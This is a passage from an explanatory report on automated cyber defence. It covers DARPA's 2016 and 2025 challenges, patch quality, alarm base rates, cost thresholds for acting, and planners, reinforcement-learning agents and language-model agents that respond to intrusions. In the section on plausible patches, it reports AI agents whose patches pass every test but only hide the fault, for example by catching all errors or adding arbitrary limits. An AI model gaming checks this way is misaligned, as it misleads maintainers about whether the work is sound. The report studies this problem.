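| Jima (CSDS) | 246,437 | 22 | −10,659 |
| Crspy (Disekt) | 236,248 | 210 | −24,690 |

Mayhem won $2 million, although it captured its last flag in round 49 and did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds. It had become too slow at receiving data from the game. It led Xandra by 9,544 points after round 49. Only Xandra outscored it after that, and Mayhem still won by 8,006 points. From round 71 to round 94, Mayhem scored exactly what a machine that had never patched or attacked anything would have scored.

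An idle machine lost so few points because the machines were weak attackers. They exploited only 20 of the 82 programs used in the final, according to Price and colleagues. The other 62 also had deliberate flaws, but the referee did not use the program authors' attacks in the final as it had in the qualifying round. An unpatched program therefore got full marks for security as long as no rival exploited it, so full marks did not show that a program was sound.

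Mayhem also patched sparingly while it was working, replacing only ten programs. It ranked first on availability but sixth on both security and attack. The attack ranking understates how well it attacked, since it exploited ten programs in the first 49 rounds, more than any other machine.

### Whether to patch at all

Team Shellphish expected the machines to exploit about 70% of the programs, so its system, Mechanical Phish, patched almost everything in advance. It produced patches for 78 programs and had to withdraw 17, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it down too much. In the team's tests before the final, fewer than 2% of patches had failed.

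The Mechanical Phish team later recalculated its score under other strategies. If Mechanical Phish had never patched, it would have scored 267,065 and come second. If it had patched each program only after launching its own attack on it, it would have scored 271,506 and beaten Mayhem. A machine that connected and did nothing else would have scored 255,678, enough for third place and $750,000. A simpler count from DARPA's round data puts the idle machine at 258,500, also in third place. This count gives it 200 points for an unexploited program and 100 for an exploited one.

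These scores are hypothetical, and rivals might have played differently against an unpatched machine. Some may have held back attacks that no longer worked on anyone. But Davidson's estimate of the points Mechanical Phish lost by defending is within 500 points of Team Shellphish's own estimate of its gain had it never patched, so the estimated loss is probably about right.

Patching every program could still have scored better than doing nothing, if the patches had been fast and perfect. On the same simple count, an idle machine would have lost 25,900 points to rivals' attacks, while a machine that took each of the 82 programs down for one round would have lost at most 16,400 to downtime. But Mechanical Phish's patches were imperfect, and a bug made it submit some programs more than once. Patching in advance would also have been more worthwhile against stronger attackers.

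Price and colleagues thought the best plan was to wait for a successful attack and then patch. That requires a machine to detect successful attacks, which Team Shellphish found very difficult. The game reported crashes, but a crash was an unreliable sign of an exploit.

Mechanical Phish also misjudged its own repairs. In round 39 it patched one program, and for the next two rounds the measured performance of all its other patched programs fell sharply, because the measurements for one program were affecting those for the rest. Mechanical Phish treated the readings as accurate and withdrew its patches. Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round*, the archived record of round 42, lists seven programs that Shellphish replaced at once. With those seven offline, the machine scored 1,600 points while most of its rivals scored about 2,900. An engineer who saw so many patches get worse at the same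 time would probably have suspected a measurement error.

### Mayhem against human teams

The day after the final, Mayhem entered DEF CON's Capture the Flag, an annual contest for some of the world's best hacking teams. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, said in an announcement by DARPA (2016) that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking."

Mayhem came last of 15 teams in the human contest, with 72,047 points against 113,555 for the winners, a Carnegie Mellon team that Brumley mentored. It finished just behind the next team's 73,368, and Brumley says it was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. The comparison slightly favours Mayhem because the humans were competing in the machine contest's format. *DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, a student poster by Musca, notes that the human contest adopted this format so that Mayhem could take part.

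Brumley recalls that his human players suspected one line of code but couldn't work out how to exploit it. Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second because it could track a program state too complicated for a person to follow. People were better at guessing where to look and at inventing new kinds of attack. This comparison was fair in 2016 but is a poor guide to what AI can do a decade later.

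### Evidence for unsupervised defence

The contest showed that software could find a flaw, prove it, write a repair, install it and check the result without human help. DARPA had included imitations of famous old flaws, and Davidson reports that machines identified and patched some of them in under five minutes, including the one behind the SQL Slammer worm. No human team worked that fast when Slammer appeared in 2003, but the worm spread so quickly that a five-minute repair would have helped only the machines it had not yet reached.

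The contest is much weaker evidence that anyone should leave such a system unsupervised on a working network. The referee simulated users by sending requests with known correct answers, and after every round it told each machine how well its patched programs were working. A hospital has no such referee, and may discover that a patch has broken something only when a nurse reports a problem. DECREE's programs stored nothing, so a bad patch could not corrupt anyone's records, and a machine could always restore the original program.

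The machines also spent little time on the kind of defence that the hospital with the stolen password needs. They fixed programs, and did not have to map an unfamiliar network or decide whether a person logging in was an intruder. They could filter network traffic, which is closer to everyday intrusion response, but only two teams used the filters, largely because the others could not predict how much a filter would slow their programs down.

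The contest could not harm outsiders, because every computer within reach belonged to it and the operators had agreed to be attacked. Even so, one team's attacks captured a flag and then left the victim's processor running in an endless loop, which could slow down unrelated programs on the same host. Price and colleagues did not check whether any such slowdown changed scores. On a rented server, those unrelated programs would belong to other customers.

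Mayhem used largely the same analysis to patch its own programs and exploit its rivals', which is why legal writers have since used it as an example of automated hack-back. In Las Vegas, the referee decided when an attack ran and which computer it reached, and the air gap kept the attack from going any further.

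## What did the AI Cyber Challenge add?

The AI Cyber Challenge was DARPA's second contest between cyber reasoning systems, and the first to test them on real-world software. DARPA ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. Forty-two teams entered, seven reached the final, and a system called Atlantis won. Most of the 2016 finalists had lost points by defending, but in 2025 the systems repaired about two-thirds of the flaws the organisers planted. Researchers also used software flaws from the contest to measure how often a patch passes every automatic test but is still wrong.

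### Real projects and no attacks

The organisers planted flaws in existing open-source projects, whereas the 2016 contest used small programs written for it. The flaws were mostly handmade imitations of old bugs, so that language models could not simply remember the answers. *SoK*, the most detailed study of the contest, lists 24 projects in the scored part of the final, 14 in C and ten in Java. They include the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, which has about 4.9 million lines of code.

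The machines received source code instead of binaries, so they could repair a program by editing a few lines, as a programmer would. They could also call large language models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI over an otherwise closed network. Most teams combined the models with fuzzing. A fuzzer has difficulty producing valid input for a complicated format, but a model can read the code that handles the format and write a script that produces it. *SoK* ran an ordinary fuzzer for comparison, and it missed 22 planted flaws that the machines together had found, 14 of them in Java.

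The contest imitated ordinary software development, and the machines did not attack each other. When a project released a new version, they had 12 hours to search all of its code, and when somebody proposed a change, they had six hours to check it. To prove a flaw, a machine had to produce an input that made the program crash or hang, but it did not have to take control of the program, which the 2016 contest had required. Every scored project already had "harnesses", small test programs that feed input to one part of the software. The organisers did not score the five challenges that lacked them.

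A correct patch earned up to six points and a proof up to two, and both values halved by the deadline. The organisers multiplied the score for each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r was the share of accurate submissions. A team with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, and one with 40% lost 13% of its score. A patch that broke one of the project's functional tests scored nothing but did not lower r, which was more lenient than the 2016 scoring.

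### One flaw in SQLite

Team Atlanta, which built Atlantis, drew its members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. The repair the team has described most fully was for a real flaw in SQLite, one of the most widely used database engines. An earlier version of Atlantis found the flaw during the semifinal in August 2024.

Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* explains the mistake. One part of SQLite's text search accepts options in pairs, a name followed by a value, such as "case_sensitive 1". The code read the list two items at a time without checking that each name had a value. If a user typed only the name, the code read one place past the end of the list. SQLite fills this memory with zeros, so the code read an empty address, tried to use it and crashed. A one-line database command can trigger the crash.

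*ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how the final version of the system handles such a crash. Several bug-finding programs search independently. When one finds a crashing input, a manager program reruns it to confirm that the crash is repeatable, and compares the crash with earlier ones to discard duplicates. This filter matters because only 118 of the 1,003 inputs that Atlantis produced in the final passed verification.

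Atlantis then passes the crash to its patching agents, programs in which a language model reads code, edits it and runs tools in a loop. Each agent edits the source, rebuilds the program, replays the crashing input and runs the project's tests. If something fails, the agent gets the error messages and tries again. Once an agent succeeds, Atlantis itself rebuilds and retests the patch, and checks that the agent has changed only source files and not the harness. The system had eight agents because no single design worked in every case. In the final, they produced passing patches for 42 flaws, while the best agent alone produced them for 29.

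Atlantis patched the SQLite flaw by checking whether a value exists before reading it and returning an error if it does not. Building, patching and testing took about 15 minutes. When a team member gave the same crash to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple prompt, the model's patch stopped the crash but still let the code read past the end of the list. SQLite's maintainer looked for the same mistake elsewhere and added a similar check to three functions. Two of them turned out to have one already, so this first fix was less tidy than Atlantis's. The maintainer later replaced it with a simpler test that the number of items is even.

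The discovery also prompted Google to try its own agent, Big Sleep, on SQLite. Google Project Zero (2024) reported that Big Sleep found an exploitable flaw. The developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release.

### Buttercup and RoboDuck

Trail of Bits, whose slow patches had kept it out of the 2016 final, came second with Buttercup. Its engineers divided the work into fixed steps and used language models only where ordinary tools fell short. Separate agents analyse the cause, write the patch and study failures, but Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* describes the data flow between them as mostly deterministic. The company avoided the most powerful reasoning models because it expected cheaper ones to handle small, well-defined tasks.

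Theori, a team from the United States and South Korea, gave the models much more freedom. Its system, RoboDuck, starts from a list of suspected flaws, and its agents then try to prove and repair each one. RoboDuck could also submit a patch for a flaw it had never triggered, and Team Atlanta credits it with three correct patches of this kind. Team Atlanta decided against this approach for its own system, Atlantis, because it wanted to test every patch against a real crash.

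Only 44% of Theori's submissions were accurate. It lost 16.3 points as a result and finished 8.7 points behind second place. *SoK* found that the invalid patches came mostly in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because agents working in parallel submitted overlapping patches. This suggests that the lack of proofs for some patches was not the main cause.

### The final

The scored round began on 26 June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours, during which the teams could not intervene in their systems. DARPA announced the results at the DEF CON conference in August. The figures below come from Kim and colleagues, and the spending figures cover computing and language models.

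| System (team) | Score | Flaws found | Correct patches | Accurate submissions | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 392.76 | 43 | 31 | 91% | $103,300 |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 219.35 | 28 | 19 | 89% | $39,600 |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 210.68 | 34 | 20 | 44% | $31,800 |
| FuzzingBrain (All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain) | 153.70 | 28 | 14 | 54% | $75,400 |
| Artiphishell (Shellphish) | 135.89 | 28 | 11 | 95% | $57,800 |
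| BugBuster (42-b3yond-6ug) | 105.03 | 41 | 3 | 89% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | 9.59 | 1 | 1 | 43% | $7,800 |

Between them, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. Andrew Carney, who ran the contest, presented these results on stage as 77% found and 61% patched, out of 70 planted flaws (Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives 86% and 68%, and an editor's note explains that the contest's administrator later corrected the total to 63. *SoK* also counts 63, so the higher percentages are correct, although news reports such as The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* still carry the old figure. DARPA's text misleadingly describes the 68% as the share patched "of the vulnerabilities identified". The 43 patched flaws are 68% of all 63, and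 80% of the 54 identified.

The machines also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C and 12 in Java. They patched 11, all in Java. *SoK* gives higher counts, with 25 such flaws and 12 patches. Of the 15 Java flaws it lists, 14 make a program run out of memory or stack space, which can take a service down but would not normally let an intruder in.

The average patch took 45 minutes, down from two hours in the semifinal. DARPA also advertised a cost of about $152 per task, but it counted any successful submission as a task, including a proof or a judgement on a warning. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched. A single system would cost less per flaw, because the teams duplicated one another's work. Atlantis spent about $3,300 per correct patch and RoboDuck about $1,600. Both figures are higher than $152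 but still low compared with the cost of a skilled engineer's time.

### Why Atlantis won

Atlantis won mainly because it kept running. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Buttercup stopped working after the third and RoboDuck after the fourth. BugBuster found 41 flaws but got credit for only three patches because of a bug in the code that submitted them. Lacrosse produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and then crashed.

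Basic techniques were enough to find or fix many of the flaws. In the tests reported in *SoK*, an ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws, and two simple patching agents correctly fixed 31 and 33 when given the inputs that caused the crashes. *SoK* concludes that a system that applied these techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

Team Atlanta came close to a failure of its own. Hours before the deadline, its engineers noticed that a rule meant to protect the harnesses told Atlantis not to patch files with "fuzz" in their path. The organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the name of every project in the practice rounds, and the rule would have blocked every patch if they had done the same in the final. They didn't, but the team had no way of knowing that beforehand.

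A system like this that stalls while checking a new software release delays the project by a few days, but one that stalls while guarding a network leaves it undefended until somebody notices. For unsupervised response, the two stalled systems are therefore at least as important a result as the 43 patches.

The contest also tested whether the systems could tell real warnings from false ones. The organisers sent out 13 warnings in the format that code-scanning tools use, and five of them were false. BugBuster judged ten correctly and Artiphishell nine. Atlantis accepted a warning only if it matched a crash it had already found, and it still accepted two of the false ones. Thirteen warnings are too few for a reliable error rate, but these results give no reason to think that the systems had solved the problem of false positives.

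### Patches that pass every test

Researchers call a patch "plausible" if the program still builds, the known crash no longer happens and the project's tests pass. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on one of the patching systems behind Atlantis, warns that a plausible patch may only hide the symptom, for example by removing an important function. Team Atlanta gives the example of wrapping a whole Java program in code that catches every error and lets the program continue.

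*SoK* measured how often this happens by giving two agents the crashing inputs for all 63 planted flaws. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code and a simple agent from Atlantis, both running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two people independently read the patches that passed every automatic check. Claude Code had passing patches for 53 flaws, and the reviewers rejected its patches for 20 of these (38%). The Atlantis agent had passing patches for 57, and they rejected its patches for 26 (46%). Running the models cost $341 in total, and reviewing the patches took two person-weeks.

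Some of the rejected patches stopped an endless loop by adding an arbitrary limit without fixing the cause. One removed a line that frees memory, which created a leak. Another stopped a crash in an image library but gave pixels at the edge of the picture the wrong colour, an error that no test checked for. Such mistakes can be worse than a crash in one respect, because people may keep using the program for months without noticing them.

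The contest's own systems probably did better, though the official numbers are hard to interpret. *SoK* gives patch accuracies of 84% for Atlantis, 79% for Buttercup, 32% for RoboDuck and 23% for FuzzingBrain, but the scoring also counted redundant patches as inaccurate. Of the 42 flaws for which Atlantis had passing patches, the organisers awarded points for 31 after manual inspection, without telling the team why the others failed. On these figures, between a sixth and a quarter of Atlantis's passing patches did not count. Artiphishell's accuracy was 100%, partly because it fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, but only 11 of its patches were accepted.

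These error rates are much lower than those of earlier tools. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites a study by Bui and colleagues in which older repair tools properly fixed fewer than 10% of real flaws. But a maintainer who accepted every plausible patch from a 2025 system would still have accepted many bad ones.

### Finding and fixing flaws in late 2026

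Models have improved a great deal since the final. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, a review from November 2026, concludes that agents can find, confirm and patch flaws in real software without human help. Agents have checked their own patches since October 2025, when Google and the company AISLE each described a system that tests whether a patch fixes the root cause and breaks nothing else. The review rates patches from the best models, which only selected partners can use, as expert work, and those from public models one grade lower. Researchers have measured patching and patch checking less than any other part of the process. On one benchmark of real fixes, a model acting as judge disagreed with a careful human reader in 15% of cases.

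The contest systems have spread slowly. All seven teams published their code, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were largely unusable outside the original teams because each depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer exists. They built a framework that runs such systems on ordinary machines, moved Atlantis to it and found ten new bugs in eight projects, three of them serious. Trail of Bits (2025) released a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop, and DARPA and ARPA-H offered each team $200,000 to integrate its system into critical software.

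Meanwhile, *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's total of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the figure for all of 2025. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that one Anthropic model had found. In the same month, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and others had outages, and some observers suspected that hurried patches were causing them. If they are right, the designers of the 2016 contest had good reason to penalise downtime heavily.

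Human review of bug reports, more than of patches, is now a bottleneck for many open-source projects. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, one of the projects in the 2025 final. In February 2026 he ended its payments for bug reports after receiving many invented ones. Most reports are now competent, but there are a great many of them. Stenberg (2026) says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that it takes hours to days to decide whether a report describes a security flaw or just a bug, and that the fix is usually quick after that. Software that writes the patch therefore saves him only the shorter part of the work.

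The title of GitHub's own account, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026), is more optimistic about patches. The account describes a pilot with Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This supports Stenberg's point as much as GitHub's, since a person or a tool had to sort the findings. Maintainers with little money are in the worst position, and Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, notes that AI coding tools give them still more to review.

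The time available for review is also shrinking. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public hints about a flaw into a working attack before the fix is out. A maintainer who spends two days reviewing a patch may give attackers two days to use the flaw. This is the best argument for letting machines release some patches without human review, but the delay lasts hours or days, and a project could also shorten it by paying for more reviewers.

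### Repair is not response

The contest tested repairing software before an attack, when a person often still has time to read the patch. Repairs took 45 minutes on average, which is quick for that work but longer than the average of 29 minutes that intruders tracked by CrowdStrike took to reach a second machine. A patch to source code also gives no protection until someone builds, releases and installs it. Hospital A in Ireland had left a known vulnerability unpatched, so writing patches faster might not have kept the intruder out.

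Repair also has a test that live response lacks. Atlantis can replay the input that caused a crash and check whether the patched program still crashes, and Team Atlanta says that running many agents at once works only when such a check exists. Software that suspends a nurse's account has no equivalent test, because the suspicious activity will stop whether an intruder or the nurse was using the account.

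## How does automated intrusion response decide and act?

Automated intrusion response is software that reacts to a detected intrusion on its own, for example by isolating a computer or suspending an account. Whether it responds appropriately depends mostly on the evidence it has before it acts. That evidence is usually weaker than the detector's accuracy figures suggest, because almost all network activity is harmless.

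### From sensor to rollback

Suppose again that an intruder is using a nurse's password in a hospital network. Sensors record logins, programs starting and connections between machines, and a detector turns those records into a score. It may look for signatures (patterns known from earlier attacks) or anomalies (behaviour unusual for that account or machine). A nurse's account that logs in at three in the morning and connects to forty computers would get a high anomaly score, but so might an administrator's account during a routine overnight update.

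An intrusion detector needs more time to collect better evidence. In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues sorted the clues a detector can use into four levels by the computing they need. Clues at the lowest level, such as the type of service a connection asks for, are available from the first packet of data. Those at the highest level compare a connection with many earlier ones, which takes about 100 times as much computing, and are ready only when the connection has ended. Software that has to act in milliseconds must often rely on the weakest clues.

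The software then compares the score with a threshold, chooses an action and sends commands to whatever controls access, such as the firewall or the directory of accounts. A command can fail, or it can succeed without stopping the intruder, since a session that is already open may stay open after the account is suspended. A well-designed system therefore checks its sensors again to see whether the activity has stopped.

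Software can undo some mistaken actions. It can re-enable an account in a second, or set a firewall rule to expire after an hour in case nobody reviews it. But it can't restore a wiped disk without a copy. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) reproduces a sample ransomware plan in which the defender disconnects the infected server, looks for other victims and copies the disk before wiping it. Even a perfect rollback restores only the settings and can't reverse the disruption already caused, such as a hospital ward going twenty minutes without its drug charts.

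### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a network produces a million events a day and 10 of them are malicious. The detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Events a day | Alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 9.9 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | about 1,000 |

Only about 1% of the alarms are real. People who hear "99% detection" tend to expect about 99% of alarms to be real because they forget how rare attacks are, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. Detecting every attack would barely help, adding only a tenth of a real alarm per day. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1 in 100,000 would leave about 10 false alarms a day, and half of all alarms would then be real.

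*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument using the example of a small office with a million log records and one or two attempted intrusions a day. Axelsson found that even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With many more false alarms than that, he expected the security officer to learn to ignore every alarm. An automated response system would instead act on all 1,000 false alarms every day.

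Two decades later Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that false-positive rates had improved tenfold at best while traffic had grown by more than that. He calculated that on a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day, a typical false-positive rate of 0.37% would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour, and checking them would take nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. The case is extreme because he counted each packet as an event, and he accepts that detectors that judge whole sessions do better. Still, an organisation with that many alarms could not hire enough people to check them and should not let software act on them unchecked.

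Working products seem to do much better, probably because they rely heavily on known attack patterns and merge related alarms. Erbacher cites a survey by FireEye, a security vendor, in which 37% of large companies received more than 10,000 alerts a month. FireEye counted 52% of those alerts as false.

### How much confidence an action needs

A weak alarm can still justify a cheap action. Let p be the probability that an attack is under way, C the cost of acting wrongly, and L the loss from not acting when the attack is real. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C and waiting has an expected cost of p × L, so acting is better when

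p > C / (C + L)

This is a simple case of a rule in Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Elkan points out that a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because the occasional fraud would cost so much.

If L is 100 in arbitrary units, and isolating an office computer by mistake might do 4 units of harm, the confidence required to act is 4/104, or about 4%. Mistakenly disabling a server outside the network might do 1,000 units of harm, because other customers go offline too, so the confidence required is 1,000/1,100, or about 91%.

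A single alarm from the detector above does not justify isolating the computer or disabling the server. It is real about 1% of the time, which only justifies actions with a C of about 1 or less, such as asking the user for a second proof of identity. If an equally accurate and fully independent detector also flags the event, the probability rises to 90.7%, which is easily enough to isolate the computer but not quite enough to disable the server. However, detectors are seldom independent. If a surgeon logs in from a conference abroad, both may flag the login for the same reason, and the second alarm then adds much less evidence than the calculation implies.

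The formula also needs numbers that defenders rarely have. A detector's score may not be a probability, and Elkan notes that one common type of classifier gives estimates too close to 0 or 1. The costs are guesses too. *Survivor* (2019) describes a response system for ordinary operating systems that rates the cost of each response in words such as "low" or "high", on the assumption that nobody has exact figures.

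L should include only the loss that the action would prevent. If disabling the server prevents only a tenth of the loss, because the intruder soon rents another, the required confidence rises from 91% to 99%. Attackers also adjust to the threshold, for instance by keeping their activity just below it. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) therefore assumes that the attacker responds as well as possible to the defender's settings, and looks for the settings that minimise the defender's loss.

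The most serious omission is who bears the harm. When the hospital isolates its own computer, the harm falls on the hospital and the people who use it, to whom it is accountable. When it disables the rented server, it benefits while other people bear C without having agreed to it. A hospital that counted only the harm to itself might set C at 4 instead of 1,000 and act on 4% confidence.

Even with honest counting, the hospital might reasonably set L at 100,000 if patients could die, which would lower the confidence needed to disable the server to 1%. Strangers would then lose their service on evidence that is wrong 99 times in 100. The formula is a fair guide to what software may do inside its own network, but it cannot give a hospital the right to sacrifice other people's money or safety.

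### Intrusion prevention and playbooks

The oldest automated responses follow rules that people fixed in advance. An intrusion detection system usually watches traffic and raises alarms, while an intrusion prevention system sits in the traffic's path and can drop a connection before it reaches its target. Each signature has a preset action, so the prevention system has hardly any choice of response. It can therefore act within milliseconds, but it cuts off genuine users just as quickly when a signature is too broad.

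Playbooks can connect several products. One for the hospital might suspend any nurse's account that logs in to more than 20 computers in five minutes, isolate the computer it is using and alert an analyst. The staff can read that rule, test it and predict what it will do, but an intruder who logs in to only 19 computers in five minutes will not trigger it.

Whoever writes the playbook must decide which alarms deserve a response. Lee and colleagues compare the damage an attack could do with the burden of responding to it, scoring both in points. In their example, an outsider who gains full control of a machine does 100 points of damage and the response scores 60, so the system should act. A scan that only looks for open services does 2 points of damage and a response scores 5 or more, so the system should just log it. They multiply these scores by the machine's importance, from 1 for a Windows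 workstation to 5 for a firewall.

The penalty added for a false alarm can equal the damage from a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unavailable. This makes sense because a user who is wrongly locked out can't use the service, whether an attacker or the defence system caused the lockout.

### Planners that look ahead

A playbook reacts to what has happened, while a planner also takes into account what the intruder may do next and what the defender could learn by waiting. *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* (Booker and Musman, 2020) describes a planner developed at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. It models response as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the defender can't see the true state of the network and must rely on sensor readings that may be wrong.

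The model has a set of states, a set of actions and a set of possible readings. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′, O(s′, a, z) is the probability of then seeing reading z, and R(s, a) is the reward. The defender keeps a probability for every state, called a belief. After each action and reading it updates the belief b:

b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, z) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) × b(s)

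A state becomes more believable if it was likely to arise and matches the current sensor readings. A policy assigns an action to each belief, and the best policy has the highest expected reward over the whole sequence of actions.

Booker and Musman's smallest example has four computers, two of them valuable targets that an attacker can reach only through the other two. The defender earns 10 points for every step without a compromised target, but loses 800 if a target is compromised, which also ends the game. The defender can do nothing, reset one of the middle computers and lose 30 points, or reset everything and lose 50.

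Even this is hard to play well. If each sensor has a 10% false-positive rate, at least one of the four gives a false alarm in 34% of steps when nothing is wrong. If an attacker on a middle computer is certain to take a target on the next move, a defender looking only one step ahead should reset the computer when the probability of compromise exceeds 30/800, or about 4%. If the attacker sits idle nine steps out of ten, that threshold rises to about 38%, and the defender can wait for more readings.

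A full policy also has to allow for every later step, and some solutions to this tiny problem had more than 100,000 decision points. Booker and Musman conclude that people probably can't make such decisions in a hurry, which seems right. A supervisor also couldn't check a policy of that size by reading it.

For larger networks, Booker and Musman's planner simulates a sample of possible futures and searches the most promising ones. In one test, an intruder stole a password and used it to reach a file server. The planner restored the server, which removed the intruder but left the password working. When Booker and Musman added the option of disabling the account, the planner chose that instead, as long as the penalty assigned to disabling accounts was not too high. How well a planner responds therefore depends on the actions available to it and the penalties people assign to them.

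Between 2016 and 2019, a NATO research group with scientists from 11 countries designed a more ambitious software agent to run inside military vehicles, aircraft and networks. *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (Théron and Kott, 2019) describes the design. The agent is autonomous partly for speed, but also because a drone may have to keep radio silence and a tank crew is unlikely to include a cyber specialist.

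The agent has five main functions: sensing, planning, execution, collaboration with other agents, and learning. It compares the state of its surroundings with what that state should be. If something is wrong, one component drafts several plans and another ranks them by factors such as cost, risk and time to take effect. The execution component sends the orders and specifies what the sensors should monitor to tell whether the plan is working. If it isn't, the agent revises the plan. A separate store of goals holds the limits on what the agent may do.

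This feedback loop is the best part of the design, since a playbook may simply run to its end. But the group produced an architecture, not a tested product, and in 2019 it expected daily military use to be at least 10 to 15 years away. Théron and Kott also argue that people must weigh any drawback of such agents against the death and destruction an enemy could cause if the agents were not used. In the formula, this makes L very large, which would justify almost any action.

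### Learning agents in simulated contests

An agent can also learn its policy by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. It defends a simulated network many times, gains or loses points, and gradually favours the actions that score well. Nobody can train an agent this way against live intrusions in a working network, such as a hospital's, so the evidence comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks.

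The best-known simulations are the CAGE challenges, run by a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the second challenge, one agent defended a small office network against scripted attackers. It could examine a computer, remove malware, set up decoys or restore a computer to a clean state. Of these actions, only restoring a computer carried a points penalty, according to *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025).

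Learned agents do well in these games. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) reports that a learned agent clearly beat one that only restored computers, one that acted at random and one that did nothing. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a winning agent that lost an average of 8.09 points over 100 steps against the scripted attacker it did worst against. It would have lost 10 points for a single step in which the attacker controlled the main server.

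However, high scores can reflect quirks of the simulator. *CybORG++* (2024) identified bugs in the one used for the second challenge. Several defensive actions malfunctioned, and some successful attacks incurred no penalty or went undetected. These bugs probably shaped the strategies agents learned.

The fourth challenge has a larger network and a team of five defending agents. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) reports a rerun of the challenge's two main published defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, which got average scores of −191 and −131, close to the published ones. The researchers then altered the scripted attacker, without giving it new techniques, so that it gained control of computers faster, returned to computers it already held and spent more time doing damage. In matched tests, both defenders lost about six times as many points as against the usual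 attacker. KEEP scored −1,116 and H-MARL Expert scored −843.

The scores are also noisy. Two identical copies of a defender can score up to 14.9 points apart because of chance in their choices, while 4.65 points separated the top two entries on the leaderboard. The simulator silently discards orders to busy agents, but deducts a point if the order was to restore a computer. When Rice and colleagues switched off the check that stops H-MARL Expert from sending orders to busy agents, it lost 146 more points per game, although it carried out the same actions.

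Only 45.6% of KEEP's restores were correct by its own criterion, which is more worrying for a working network. This may be sensible in the game, where a needless restore carries a small penalty and a low C justifies acting on weak evidence. A hospital would probably want a higher penalty, because at that rate it would wipe about two computers for every one that needed it.

### Language-model agents

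A language model can read logs and alarms as text, so it doesn't need a custom simulator to learn from. *COHORT* (2026) adds that language-model agents can explain their actions and adapt to new networks more easily than agents trained only by reinforcement learning.

Early results with language models were poor. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested small models in the fourth CAGE challenge. KEEP scored better than a team of only language models, and learned agents ran about 104 times faster. Until the researchers defined the action "Remove", which deletes malicious programs, a model misinterpreted it as disconnecting a computer. Current models are far stronger, but ambiguous commands are still a risk whenever software turns text into action.

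Gao and colleagues built a planner around a language model small enough to run on ordinary hardware. It tracks recovery with six yes-or-no questions: whether the defender has contained the attack, assessed it, preserved the evidence, evicted the intruder, hardened the system and restored service. The model proposes several actions and predicts the alarms that would follow each one. It then simulates the rest of the recovery after each action and picks the action that leads to the fastest recovery. If the real alarms differ from the prediction, it revises its hypothesis about the attack and plans again.

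On logs from past incidents, this led to recoveries up to 23% faster than with much larger general-purpose models. But the planner took about 20 minutes to write a five-action plan, which would leave nine minutes to act against the average intruder in CrowdStrike's figures and no time against the fastest. *AgentSOC* (2026), a proof of concept that ranks ways of containing an intruder by urgency and tolerable downtime, completed its reasoning in about half a second. Language models can therefore work at machine speed on some tasks, though probably not when they must simulate every option at length.

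Models have had more trouble with restraint. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) tested four models on 40 simulated incidents each, in which an intruder moved from a phishing email towards stealing data. The models could investigate, isolate computers, block internet domains and reset users' accounts.

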